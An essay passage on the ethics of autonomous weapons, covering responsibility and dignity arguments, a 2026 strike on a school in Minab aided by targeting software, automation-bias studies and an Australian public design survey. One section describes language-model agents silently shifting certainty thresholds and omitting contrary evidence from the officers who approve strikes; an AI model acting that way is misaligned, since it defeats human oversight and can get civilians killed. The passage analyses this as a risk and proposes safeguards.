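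Taken literally, it would rule out much of ordinary warfare. When a bomber crew destroys a barracks from high altitude, no one considers each of the soldiers asleep inside. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, argued that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for enemy soldiers in a way that accepted weapons do not. A reply also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016) calls that distinction illusory.

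A weaker version of the claim does distinguish the bomb from an autonomous weapon. Somebody decided to attack that barracks, that night, knowing that there were people in it. Whoever activates an autonomous weapon knows what kind of target it will look for, but not which one it will hit or when. Landmines are the extreme case, because whoever lays one may have no idea who will step on it years later. On the weaker claim, then, landmines are wrong and the bomb is permissible. Many governments hold roughly this position, and a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines. But governments banned them largely because of whom they maimed, so the treaty is only modest support for an argument about dignity.

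Simpson and Müller expect the feeling of disrespect to fade with familiarity, as it did with artillery. It might, but soldiers had been familiar with landmines for decades before the ban, and people can also get used to things that are wrong.

Having a person involved also doesn't guarantee that anyone considers the victim's life. The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets gave them very little consideration. If dignity requires real attention, many decisions made by people also fail to respect it.

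Accuracy poses the hardest challenge to the dignity argument. If human troops shot 10 per cent of surrendering soldiers and machines shot 2 per cent, most soldiers about to surrender would choose to face the machine, and it seems odd to insist on the human out of respect for them. Simpson and Müller concede that some people might accept a higher risk of death to avoid being killed by a robot. An army could respect that preference if it knew about it, but can't assume that everyone shares it.

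Before the soldier surrenders, the choice is less clear. The ICRC points out that a person can decide not to attack a lawful target. Someone who sees an exhausted enemy soldier limping home might let them go, while a machine that followed the law perfectly would fire whenever a target matched the description. Soldiers who are lawful targets therefore have reason to want a human opponent, for their survival as well as their dignity. Simpson and Müller's comparison of risks leaves this out because it counts only people whom it is wrong to attack.

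In its 2018 report, the ICRC concluded that people must keep control over the use of force, for ethical as well as legal reasons. It thought the concern about dignity applied everywhere, whereas claims that machines would reduce harm to civilians depended on the setting and were contentious without evidence. It thought that naming a responsible operator partly solves the legal problem, but that moral responsibility also requires a close link between what the operator intends and what the weapon does. It found these concerns most serious for weapons that target people directly, and said the concerns might rule out such weapons altogether. For weapons aimed at objects, it thought the concerns might justify limits, depending on the danger to people nearby.

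### A ban, a named commander or compensation

If Sparrow's argument succeeds, it supports banning only weapons that choose their targets in a sense that would excuse the commander. It gives no reason to ban a naval gun that shoots down missiles, or even a drone whose behaviour is merely hard to predict. The weaker dignity claim supports a broader ban in one respect, because it covers even very simple machines that pick out people by description. Neither argument shows that a ban would save lives. If machines spared many more surrendering soldiers than human troops do, a government would need to be very sure of the dignity claim to ban them.

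The replies to Sparrow support naming a responsible commander before launch, as long as that person understands the weapon and has the power to refuse to use it. They also support duties for the engineers, testers and regulators who act long before the commander does, because a commander's approval can't make up for a failure to test how the weapon responds to surrender.

Compensation is the easiest to justify because it doesn't depend on finding anyone at fault. Simpson and Müller say that a drug company may owe money to a patient harmed by a rare side effect even if the company was right to sell the drug. Danaher suggests social insurance funds that would pay victims without making any individual liable. But if money were the only consequence, a rich army could treat the payments as a running cost.

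All of these could apply to the aircraft that bombed the column. The state would pay the families at once, the commander would have to explain the decision to launch, and investigators would find out whether the engineers had tested how the aircraft responded to surrender. If they had not, there would be someone to blame after all. If everyone had done their job, the families would get money and an explanation but nobody would be convicted, just as if a stray shell had killed the soldiers on their way to surrender.

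## The Minab school strike: a person in the loop and a wrong target

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab during lessons. The aircraft in Sparrow's thought experiment knowingly bombs surrendering soldiers, whereas the officers who approved this strike mistook the school for a military base. Software had helped to put the school on the target list, but people reviewed the list and ordered the strike. Many laws and policies rely on this kind of human approval to catch errors, but it didn't catch this one.

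### The strike and the dead

The air strikes on Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time, and the missiles hit the school an hour later, according to the provincial governor, quoted by Amnesty International (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) saw evidence that the weapons were guided and highly accurate, not stray, so the missiles probably hit where someone had aimed them.

The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, which also appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its death toll is close to that of Minab's prosecutor. Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission cited the prosecutor's figures in September. The women's rights group Femena gave a higher total in *The Children of Minab*, its republication of an Iranian newspaper report by Mohammadi (2026). Iranian officials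 gave the highest total, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*.

| Source of the figure | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, in the Los Angeles Times | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Minab's prosecutor, 9 April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Femena, introducing Mohammadi | 168 | 110 pupils |
| Iranian officials in March, in Fox News | 168 to 180 | Most of the dead |

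The American government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump suggested that Iran had hit the school, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. An American official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

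The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March and had nearly finished it months before September. In October, Bloomberg reported that the findings would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). CNN had already reported that the Pentagon delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The public therefore knows of the inquiry's findings only through unnamed officials, who described parts of it to Bloomberg and said they couldn't share everything. Outsiders can't check whether these officials left out findings that would embarrass their own offices.

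### How a school stayed on the target list

The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. By 2017, the school had its own walls and entrances. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website and had been online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

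An American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Targeting staff rely on that database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility in 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, The New York Times found that targeting staff had used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, unless the staff's images were slightly older or nobody recognised the playground.

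The site was entered, along with other potential targets, into the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven can suggest targets and help officers rank ways of hitting them, and that language models such as Claude summarise documents for it. The school became a recommended target for the first day.

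A proposed target normally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. The New Indian Express reported that confidence in the site's military label stayed high throughout. Suppose each of these six groups has a 50 per cent chance of noticing that a record is out of date. If they check independently, all six will miss it only once in 64 times. If they all rely on the same database entry, they will miss it about half the time, which is little better than a single review. The number of people in the loop is therefore a poor measure of how safe the process is.

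These reviewers were also in a hurry. The Trump administration had ordered an overwhelming first assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and Maven cut much of that work to minutes. Part of that work was matching targets to the aims of the operation, so Maven may not have replaced any check on the building itself. But faster preparation lets a command send its reviewers many more targets. If only one record in 200 is out of date, a list of 1,000 targets contains five wrong sites.

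After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Biden administration built up teams that map where civilians are and propose less dangerous ways to attack. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, later cut these teams by about 90 per cent. The team at Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the Minab strike, went from ten people to one. The team might have taken a new look at the school, but nobody from it did. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory. Bloomberg's sources blamed both the cuts and the decision to leave the team out of planning, but they could not say whether a review would have raised questions about the site.

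### Did the software cause it?

In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people. They said analysts had failed to spot changes in the satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make that mistake, and that an internet search could have prevented the strike. According to Reuters, a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

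Six months later, the officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry partly blamed how people used AI. They said some Centcom personnel had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that neither the data in the system nor the task of spotting gaps in the intelligence was its responsibility, and that nothing showed its software had failed. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said users often come to expect more from such software than the contract promises.

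These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. In both, the error began with a record that people had failed to correct, and neither describes Maven as deciding by itself to attack a school. They differ over whether the software made people less likely to question the record. Maven could have had that effect even if it worked exactly as Palantir intended.

The United Nations mission found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target and that this failure went beyond negligence. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, Hindustan Times reports. The mission's findings are not binding. A White House spokeswoman replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

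The Minab strike is weak evidence about whether machines can weigh lives. The officers had the facts wrong, unlike the two commanders in the rocket example. If a record describes a building as a naval facility with no civilians in it, the expected civilian harm is close to zero, and a commander will approve the strike at any value of *w*. Arkin's governor would have approved it too. Military experts told Albergotti that the site would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school. So no person or machine decided that the target was worth the pupils' lives. The Israeli officers, by contrast, described strikes in Gaza in which the army expected and accepted civilian deaths.

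People did make a moral judgement when they decided how much checking the campaign would allow. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which was a serious reason to hit many targets at once but didn't justify leaving old records unchecked until the last few days. The compound was a fixed site, probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades, and analysts could have compared old and new images of it in any quiet month before the campaign.

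### Do people notice when a machine is wrong?

Human approval is useful only if the person would reject a bad recommendation. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite good evidence against it, makes that less likely. It can lead someone to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). If Centcom staff trusted Maven to flag old records, they made an error of omission. Recent experiments with military tasks have tested errors of commission, so they are only indirectly relevant to Minab.

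Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to play drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave an opinion, which was random, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers had warned them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot said it could be wrong.

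| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision on whether to kill when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

After the robot disagreed, the online participants did worse than chance. It made little difference whether the robot looked like a person or a camera on a stand. Participants were more reluctant to change their minds if they had first identified the people in the image as civilians, which suggests they took the task seriously.

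Their deference was partly reasonable, because someone who is unsure and believes an adviser is competent should often follow the advice. Those who changed their answers had been only about 50 per cent confident in them, and the online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. But participants never learned whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to discover that the robot was useless. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task doesn't resemble real targeting. They also didn't test a human adviser, so some of the effect may be ordinary deference to a second opinion.

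Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, did include human advisers. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide within seven or ten seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then received randomly correct or incorrect advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They changed it in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Holbrook's figures are higher, but they count only the rounds in which the robot's answer differed from the participant's. Across all rounds, Holbrook's participants switched about 30 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 35 per cent online.

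People with a moderate background in AI were the most willing to follow its advice, changing their answers 25 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. These figures include changes to the right answer, so a lower rate isn't always better. When the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, people changed their answers more often for a human than for an AI. An officer might therefore defer to a trusted analyst with an old photograph just as readily as to an AI.

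Soldiers may be less likely than the public to follow wrong advice from an AI. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's shape against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for factors such as age and skill at the task, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

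The cadets also took the adviser's reliability into account, as a good reviewer should. They switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when they read that it had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when they read that it was still in training. The public switched at almost the same rate in both cases. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but they were volunteers, and the public had answered three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI.

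Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. These rates would make distrust a far bigger problem than overtrust, but I would not put much weight on that comparison.

Across five easier rounds each, the 236 cadets would have received AI advice about 520 times. The percentages come from 516 trials, so they seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct answer. A cadet who kept that answer had not rejected any advice.

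But distrusting an automated system can also kill people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the Vincennes correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, and the crew overrode it. In 2003, by contrast, an automated system helped cause two Patriot missile accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute those accidents partly to the habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings. Human review is useful only if the reviewer trusts the machine in some cases and not in others.

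The cadets could see that the advice was wrong by looking at the aircraft, but the reviewers of the Minab target could not have found the error by comparing an old photograph with a database entry that agreed with it. Better training would have helped at Minab only if it had led someone to ask for a new photograph.

People may be warier of a machine's moral advice than of its factual claims. In the field study *Robots in the moral loop*, participants received advice on military dilemmas from a robot or a person. Many of those advised by the robot doubted its moral authority, and none mentioned following it blindly. One thought it useful for intelligence but not for advice. People's written reasons are weak evidence of what influenced them. Still, an officer who shared that participant's view would guard against bad advice, when the problem at Minab was the intelligence.

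### When approval gives false comfort

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that these policies share two flaws. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do the oversight the policies expect of them. Second, the policies let an agency justify adopting a bad algorithm by saying that a person will check it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can blame that person.

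Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public would have to approve. Under this proposal, the agency should not use an algorithm that is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, even with a person in the loop. Green does not want to remove the person and leave the algorithm in charge.

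The West Point results suggest that Green's first claim is too pessimistic about trained people, at least when they can check the answer. The second claim fits Minab better. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said during the war that humans kept the final decision on what to attack. That was true of the school, but it was little reassurance without knowing what those humans had looked at.

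An army can't publish its target lists, but it could show a parliamentary committee how often its reviewers catch mistakes. It could measure this by adding known hospitals and schools to practice lists, much as airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray scans to test their screeners. If reviewers approved a third of the planted schools, the committee would have good reason not to count their approval as a safeguard.

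### When software chooses what the officer sees

Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that a newer kind of software, agents built on language models, could reduce human approval to a formality. These agents can plan and carry out a task in many steps. Armies want such agents to merge reports from drones, satellites, intercepted calls and patrols into one picture of the battlefield. Davidovic is not writing about Maven or the Minab strike.

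Four features make these agents useful, and Davidovic thinks that the same features take judgement away from people:

- **Initiative:** the agent decides when to send another drone for a closer look and when to ask a person.
- **Interpretation:** it decides what conflicting reports mean, for example when a drone shows four vehicles and a patrol reports "a small convoy".
- **Pursuit of goals:** it breaks an order such as controlling the air over a sector into smaller tasks, and reorders them as things change.
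- **Memory:** it uses past events to judge new ones. If shade from trees once changed a vehicle's apparent colour, it may accept a less certain identification the next time.

The last example is more serious than it looks, because deciding how certain to be before an attack is a moral choice, which Arkin's design left to people. An agent that adjusts the required certainty from experience makes part of that choice, and the officer who approves the target may not know it has done so.

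Davidovic asks, at a minimum, that human judgement help to explain why an army struck one target rather than another, but not that a human make the decision at every step. Davidovic compares the officer who approves a strike to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the murder scene and that the suspect owns the same type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor signs the papers charging an innocent person, but the police officer's omission explains the mistake.

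Davidovic argues that designing and testing the agent does not put enough human judgement into its strikes, because its plans change so much with circumstances that neither the designers' intentions nor the commander's would explain a particular strike. Monitoring the agent as it works would not be enough either, because it would process far too much for people to follow without another AI system, and they would then be relying on that system's judgement.

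The analogy fits Minab well, with the analyst's 2019 note in place of the video. But people put the note in the wrong system; no agent hid it. Officers have always depended on what analysts pass up to them, so if Davidovic's standard requires the approving officer's own judgement, many strikes from long before AI would fail it. If any human judgement in the explanation is enough, the Minab strike meets the standard, since people failed to update the database, cut the civilian-protection team and set the pace. Human judgement of this kind makes it easier to say who was responsible, which matters for Sparrow's concern about blame, but it did not save the school or protect its pupils.

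An officer can question an analyst or an agent, but the agent's account of what it discarded may be as unreliable as the explanations that language models gave for their choices in simulated crises. The obvious remedy for the prosecutor is to make the police hand over evidence that points the other way. An army could similarly require an agent to list everything that counts against each target, and have people check a random sample of targets from the raw data. If ten of 1,000 targets were wrong, a thorough check of 100 would find at least one of them about 65 per cent of the time. Finding one would be a reason to stop and check the rest.

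Davidovic thinks a ban on using such agents to merge battlefield data would be unrealistic, and recommends tougher testing and fixed safeguards that no language model interprets. One such safeguard could be a simple rule that blocks any target without a picture from the past year. If the images of Minab really were seven years old, that rule would have stopped the strike until someone obtained a recent one.

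### Could better software have saved the school?

Albergotti's sources may well be right that AI could have caught the error. The military already had computer vision that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. But reviewers normally asked for that comparison only after noticing something odd, and it's unclear whether anyone asked for it at Minab. If it ran on every fixed target, no one would have to become suspicious first.

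After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. The person gave no figures for errors found, errors missed or false alarms, so it is too early to say how well the functions work.

Such checks could make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with software that is consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. Accurate software can still be worth using. Suppose that reviewers alone catch 60 per cent of outdated records and a new tool catches 90 per cent. If they work independently, they miss only 4 per cent between them. If the reviewers trust the tool and stop looking, 10 per cent get through,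 still far fewer than the 40 per cent that reviewers miss on their own. The worst case is when reviewers relax because they expect the software to perform a check that it doesn't. According to the officials who described the inquiry, some people at Centcom were in that position.

An army could also let the software veto targets but not approve them, as Arkin's governor does. A false alarm could make the army lose a lawful target or spend time checking it again, while blocking a strike on a school would harm nobody. People who object to machines deciding to kill would have little reason to object to software that can only block strikes.

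How many lives this saves depends on whether the army uses the time it gains to attack more targets. If five in every 1,000 records are out of date, reviewers who miss 40 per cent of them would let through two wrong strikes per 1,000 targets, while the tool alone would let through one per 2,000. An army that used the tool to attack 4,000 targets instead of 1,000 would therefore still carry out two wrong strikes.

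## An Australian design study: who is asked and who is left out

Engineers and officers usually decide how an autonomous weapon will work, including how much certainty is required before it fires and when it needs a person's approval. In 2023, researchers let 1,980 members of the Australian public make some of these choices for a submarine that clears mines and a drone that drops bombs. Participants had a limited budget, and 72 per cent allocated none of it to human involvement in the drone's decisions. They all lived in the country that would own the drone, so the study left out people living where it was likely to drop bombs.

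### Designing for values

Value-sensitive design is a method for working out which values a technology should serve before anyone builds it. Batya Friedman and colleagues began developing it for computer systems in the 1990s. A rifle's safety catch is a simple example of a value built into a weapon. It protects the soldier and bystanders from accidental shots but makes the soldier slightly slower to fire.

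*Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons* (Verdiesen, 2017) describes three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat as they learn more. In the conceptual investigation, they identify the values at stake and the people the technology will affect, including those who will never use it. In the empirical one, they find out how those people understand and experience the technology. In the technical one, they analyse the technology's features.

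By this standard, the designers of an armed drone should hear from a family living next door to a target, and perhaps from the soldiers it is meant to kill. In practice, researchers ask the people they can reach. Verdiesen, for example, skipped the full analysis of who was affected and focused on the general public and the military because they "were available as respondents".

### A submarine, a drone and a budget

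*Autonomous military systems beyond human control* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues, 2024) gave every feature a price and set a budget that covered at most about a quarter of the options. Participants therefore had to give up some features to get others, whereas people can tell an ordinary survey that human control matters without giving anything up. Participants also explained their choices in writing. Engineers, legal and ethical scholars and representatives of NGOs had chosen the two machines and their features. The Australian government paid for the research through a defence research centre.

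Before the design tasks, participants gave their opinion of technologies that can detect and strike a target with little or no human intervention. Fifty-four per cent supported developing them, 25 per cent were opposed unless the machines were better at this than humans, 8 per cent were opposed even then, and 13 per cent didn't know. The researchers describe a third of participants as opposed, but about three-quarters of that third might accept a machine that outperformed people.

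The submarine would detonate a mine by itself once its confidence that it had found one reached 99 per cent. Participants could pay for more human control, sensors, batteries or Australian parts. They left human control at its lowest setting more often than any other feature, with 31 per cent keeping the submarine fully autonomous. Another 61 per cent required it to request permission only when its confidence was below 99 per cent. In total, 92 per cent let it act without approval above that threshold, and 7 per cent wanted a person to approve every detonation.

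For the drone, participants chose from seven features:

| Feature | Participants who bought it |
|---|---|
| Video recordings of bombings | 40% |
| Emergency communication system | 39% |
| Extra battery power | 32% |
| Human-assisted decisions | 28% |
| Limits on where it can fly | 26% |
| A clasp for spreading seeds | 18% |
| Ability to work in a swarm | 10% |

These figures add up to 193 per cent, so the average participant bought about two features. About 28 per cent bought human-assisted decisions, the same share as if everyone had picked two of the seven features at random. Unless the features had very different prices, this suggests that participants were neither especially attached to human control nor opposed to it.

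The average hides large differences between participants. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues statistically grouped participants by their patterns of choices. In the largest group for the drone (58 per cent of participants), nobody bought human-assisted decisions, and batteries and video were the most popular features. In a second group (23 per cent), everyone bought emergency communications and about two-fifths also bought human-assisted decisions. In the remaining group (19 per cent), almost everyone bought human-assisted decisions. Even in this group, slightly more people supported autonomous strike technology than opposed it, so wanting a person involved did not necessarily mean rejecting the weapon.

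For the submarine, 69 per cent spread their money fairly evenly, while 15 per cent favoured batteries and showed little interest in human control. Another 8 per cent put human control first. The last 9 per cent changed almost nothing, perhaps because they had trouble with the sliders or didn't take the task seriously.

Many participants judged the two machines by how much danger each posed to people. One thought a wrong decision by the submarine was "not that big of an issue" deep underwater. Another wanted a person to check that the drone's target "isn't a party boat or something". Of the participants who had left the submarine fully autonomous, 23 per cent bought human-assisted decisions for the drone.

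The researchers conclude that focusing on human control can obscure other public concerns, such as whether the machine is reliable, whether anyone can verify what it hit and whether it comes back. They had presented human control as a value in its own right, but participants who paid for it mostly wanted to prevent mistakes or make sure someone was accountable. Those who wanted to prevent mistakes might stop paying for human control if machines made fewer mistakes than people, which fits the competence version of the thesis better than the standing version.

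Verdiesen's earlier results suggest the opposite. Staff at the Dutch defence ministry read about a drone strike carried out either by a human operator or by an autonomous weapon. The actions and outcome were the same in both cases, but they trusted the human-operated drone more and thought it showed more respect for human dignity. So at least some people seem to value human control for reasons other than the outcome.

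### What the default and the price decided

The drone's default design did not include human approval, and participants had to pay to add it. People often stick with a default, so if approval had been standard and participants could have removed it to save money for batteries, more would probably have kept it than chose to add it. The researchers would have had to test both versions to find out how many more.

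The budget also made human approval one of several features to buy, whereas many people regard it as a condition for using the weapon at all. Participants with that view could still express it by buying approval first, as the group of 19 per cent may have done, but none of the seven features let them choose not to build the drone.

Participants also read that the drone had hit its intended target in 98 per cent of cases. That figure doesn't show how often the intended target was itself a mistake. The missiles that destroyed the school in Minab would probably count as hits. Anyone who took 98 per cent to mean that the drone would bomb the wrong people only twice in 100 strikes was too optimistic, and might have seen little reason to pay for human approval that could prevent at most those two mistakes.

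Even experts interpret confidence figures differently. In an online deliberation, a small panel considered a drone that guards soldiers while they clear bombs from a road. In one version, the drone used facial recognition to identify three armed people as enemies with 99 per cent confidence. Military participants thought this made the drone more reliable, but a computer-vision expert considered 99 per cent too uncertain.

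The 12 experts who gave usable answers came from the military, government, research, industry and an NGO. Their first choice was for the drone only to warn the soldiers, and their second was for it to ask permission to fire. They ranked automatic firing below both, before and after discussing their values. That looks more cautious than the Australian result, but there were very few experts, and they could rank human approval highly without giving up anything else.

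### Nine countries and one conscience

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Participants rated six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. The last was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of the seven-point scale only in the United Kingdom, and only just, at 3.89. The question described a defensive system, so a drone sent to bomb another country would probably have scored lower.

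The best predictor of support across the six uses was the belief that AI benefits society, followed by hawkish views on military force. Moral opposition to letting machines kill made almost no difference to overall support, though it reduced support for the fully autonomous system. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that people's experience with everyday smart devices may matter more than their fear of autonomous weapons. If so, public support could shift for reasons that have little to do with war.

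These opinions could have some legal weight. Under the Martens clause, which dates from 1899, the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience" still protect people in war where no specific rule applies. Some opponents of autonomous weapons cite public opposition as evidence of those dictates. Surveys for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots found such opposition, but the Australian and nine-country results make it look less firm.

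However, a conscience need not be the same as majority opinion in a poll, and the clause doesn't specify whose public counts. Neither survey covered a country where people were living through a war. Jungherr and colleagues note that their sample left out Ukraine and other active conflict zones.

### The people under the drone

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues argue that citizens' values matter because armed forces in a democracy use these weapons on society's behalf. That is a good reason to ask Australians, but it doesn't justify leaving out everyone else. The researchers recommend repeating the study in countries that have military partnerships with Australia, such as NATO members. That would add more people whose governments might use the drone.

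Participants' circumstances influenced their choices. Some bought the emergency communication system because of bushfires or poor phone reception where they lived. Others bought batteries so that the drone would not have to abort an attack. Someone living beside the target would have little use for either and might prefer that the attack be aborted.

As an invented example, suppose that extra batteries would save two Australian lives over the drone's service life, that human approval would save three foreign civilians, and that the budget covers only one of these options. A participant who counts every life equally would choose human approval, while one who gives an Australian life a weight *w* of more than 1.5 foreign lives would choose the batteries. A consultation held only in Australia therefore helps to set *w* after hearing from only one of the two groups whose lives are being weighed.

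Several arguments support hearing from the other side. *The Right to AI* (2025) draws on the political theorists Robert Dahl and Jürgen Habermas for the principle that people should have input into decisions that affect them. Its examples are loans, political content and university admissions, where the people affected are usually citizens who can also vote, whereas foreign civilians can't vote in Australia. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) applies more easily across borders because it treats people as holders of rights, not merely as citizens or stakeholders, although a right not to be killed unlawfully doesn't automatically include a right to help design the drone.

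Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, apply the argument to weapons. They object that wealthy institutions design the rules for military AI while people elsewhere suffer most of the harm. They want people in the regions where armies deploy autonomous weapons to help design the rules and to be able to block projects, not just give advice. Part of their case is practical, since these people know things distant designers don't. Someone who has lived under drones may know, for instance, that local farmers carry rifles or that families run towards a bombed house to dig out survivors. A drone could misclassify either as hostile behaviour.

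### Nobody to surrender to

In *War and Massacre* (1972), the philosopher Thomas Nagel gave a different reason to consider the people affected. He suggested that some acts are wrong because the attacker could not justify them to the victim. A rescuer who leaves one person behind can say, "You understand, I have to leave you to save the others." A soldier can even tell an enemy in a bayonet fight, "It's either you or me." But nobody could say anything similar to a prisoner while torturing them for names. Nagel thought that without this kind of relation to the victim, violence becomes "a purely bureaucratic operation".

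A consequentialist can reply that if an attack can be justified to the world at large, it can also be justified to the victim, who ought to accept the justification if they are reasonable. Nagel thought this missed something about the relation between attacker and victim, but admitted that his idea needed much more development. Still, it describes the way many people think. The people in the market near the rocket store would probably want to know why the commander had put them in particular at risk, not only that fewer people died in total.

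Automation can make such a justification harder to give. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Peter Asaro argues that machines cannot engage meaningfully with the people they target, partly because they cannot give reasons for what they do. Sparrow applies Nagel's idea to autonomous weapons in *Robots and Respect* and finds that the relation between attacker and victim is missing when the machine decides to attack.

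The problem is most practical when someone tries to surrender. A person facing a soldier can raise their hands, shout or plead, and the soldier can respond even to a gesture that nobody planned for. Designers of an autonomous weapon decide beforehand what will make it hold fire. If they did not anticipate a gesture and the system can't interpret it, the gesture won't stop the weapon. Critics cited in *Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) say that such weapons cannot recognise the subtle signs that someone is trying to surrender. The article itself defends the weapons as a step towards less brutal warfare.

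How much automation reduces people's chances of surrendering depends on what it replaces. Nobody can surrender to an artillery shell, so a drone that recognised even a white flag would be an improvement. If the drone replaced a patrol of soldiers, people would lose some of their chance to surrender. None of the seven features in the Australian study was a way for people on the ground to signal surrender, though a human reviewer might have noticed them trying.

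A human can still make the decision in advance. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", with which commanders would set out what a weapon may do and remain responsible for it. Patients also leave instructions for times when they can't speak for themselves, but those concern their own bodies, while a commander's directives concern other people's. An advance directive can keep the commander responsible, but it doesn't give the person with raised hands anyone to speak to.

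### Can an army consult its targets?

Automation moves part of the decision to use force to the design stage, which makes it more important who takes part in the design. A soldier with a rifle still makes the final decision on the spot, so the argument need not imply that armies should ask their enemies to help design rifles.

The objection that enemies can't be consulted is harder to answer. Australia doesn't know whom it will fight. A hostile government would choose who spoke for its people and could use the talks to learn the drone's weaknesses. If enemy soldiers knew which gesture made the drone hold fire, some might fake it. A soldier who is fighting also has no right to veto a lawful attack.

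These are good reasons not to give an enemy control over a weapon. But enemies already agree on some rules in advance, and a white flag works because both sides know what it means. *Robots and Respect* considers a convention under which all combatants would carry a "surrender beacon" that machines could detect. That would require similar cooperation and would not help an unconscious soldier.

A government could reply that the laws of war already protect civilians, whether or not anyone consults them, and that civil society speaks for them. Legal protection does have the advantage of covering civilians who are unpopular, unreachable or too young to answer a survey, and NGOs helped to choose the features in the Australian study. But the law does not specify how many civilian deaths are excessive, and an NGO may argue well for people who never chose it to represent them.

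The people affected also include those whom a weapon would protect. Residents of a town under daily missile attack may want autonomous air defences as soon as possible, and they have as much right to be heard as the civilians on the other side. Asking everyone affected could therefore lead to more automation. A vote would not settle the disagreement fairly, because the country with more people would win.

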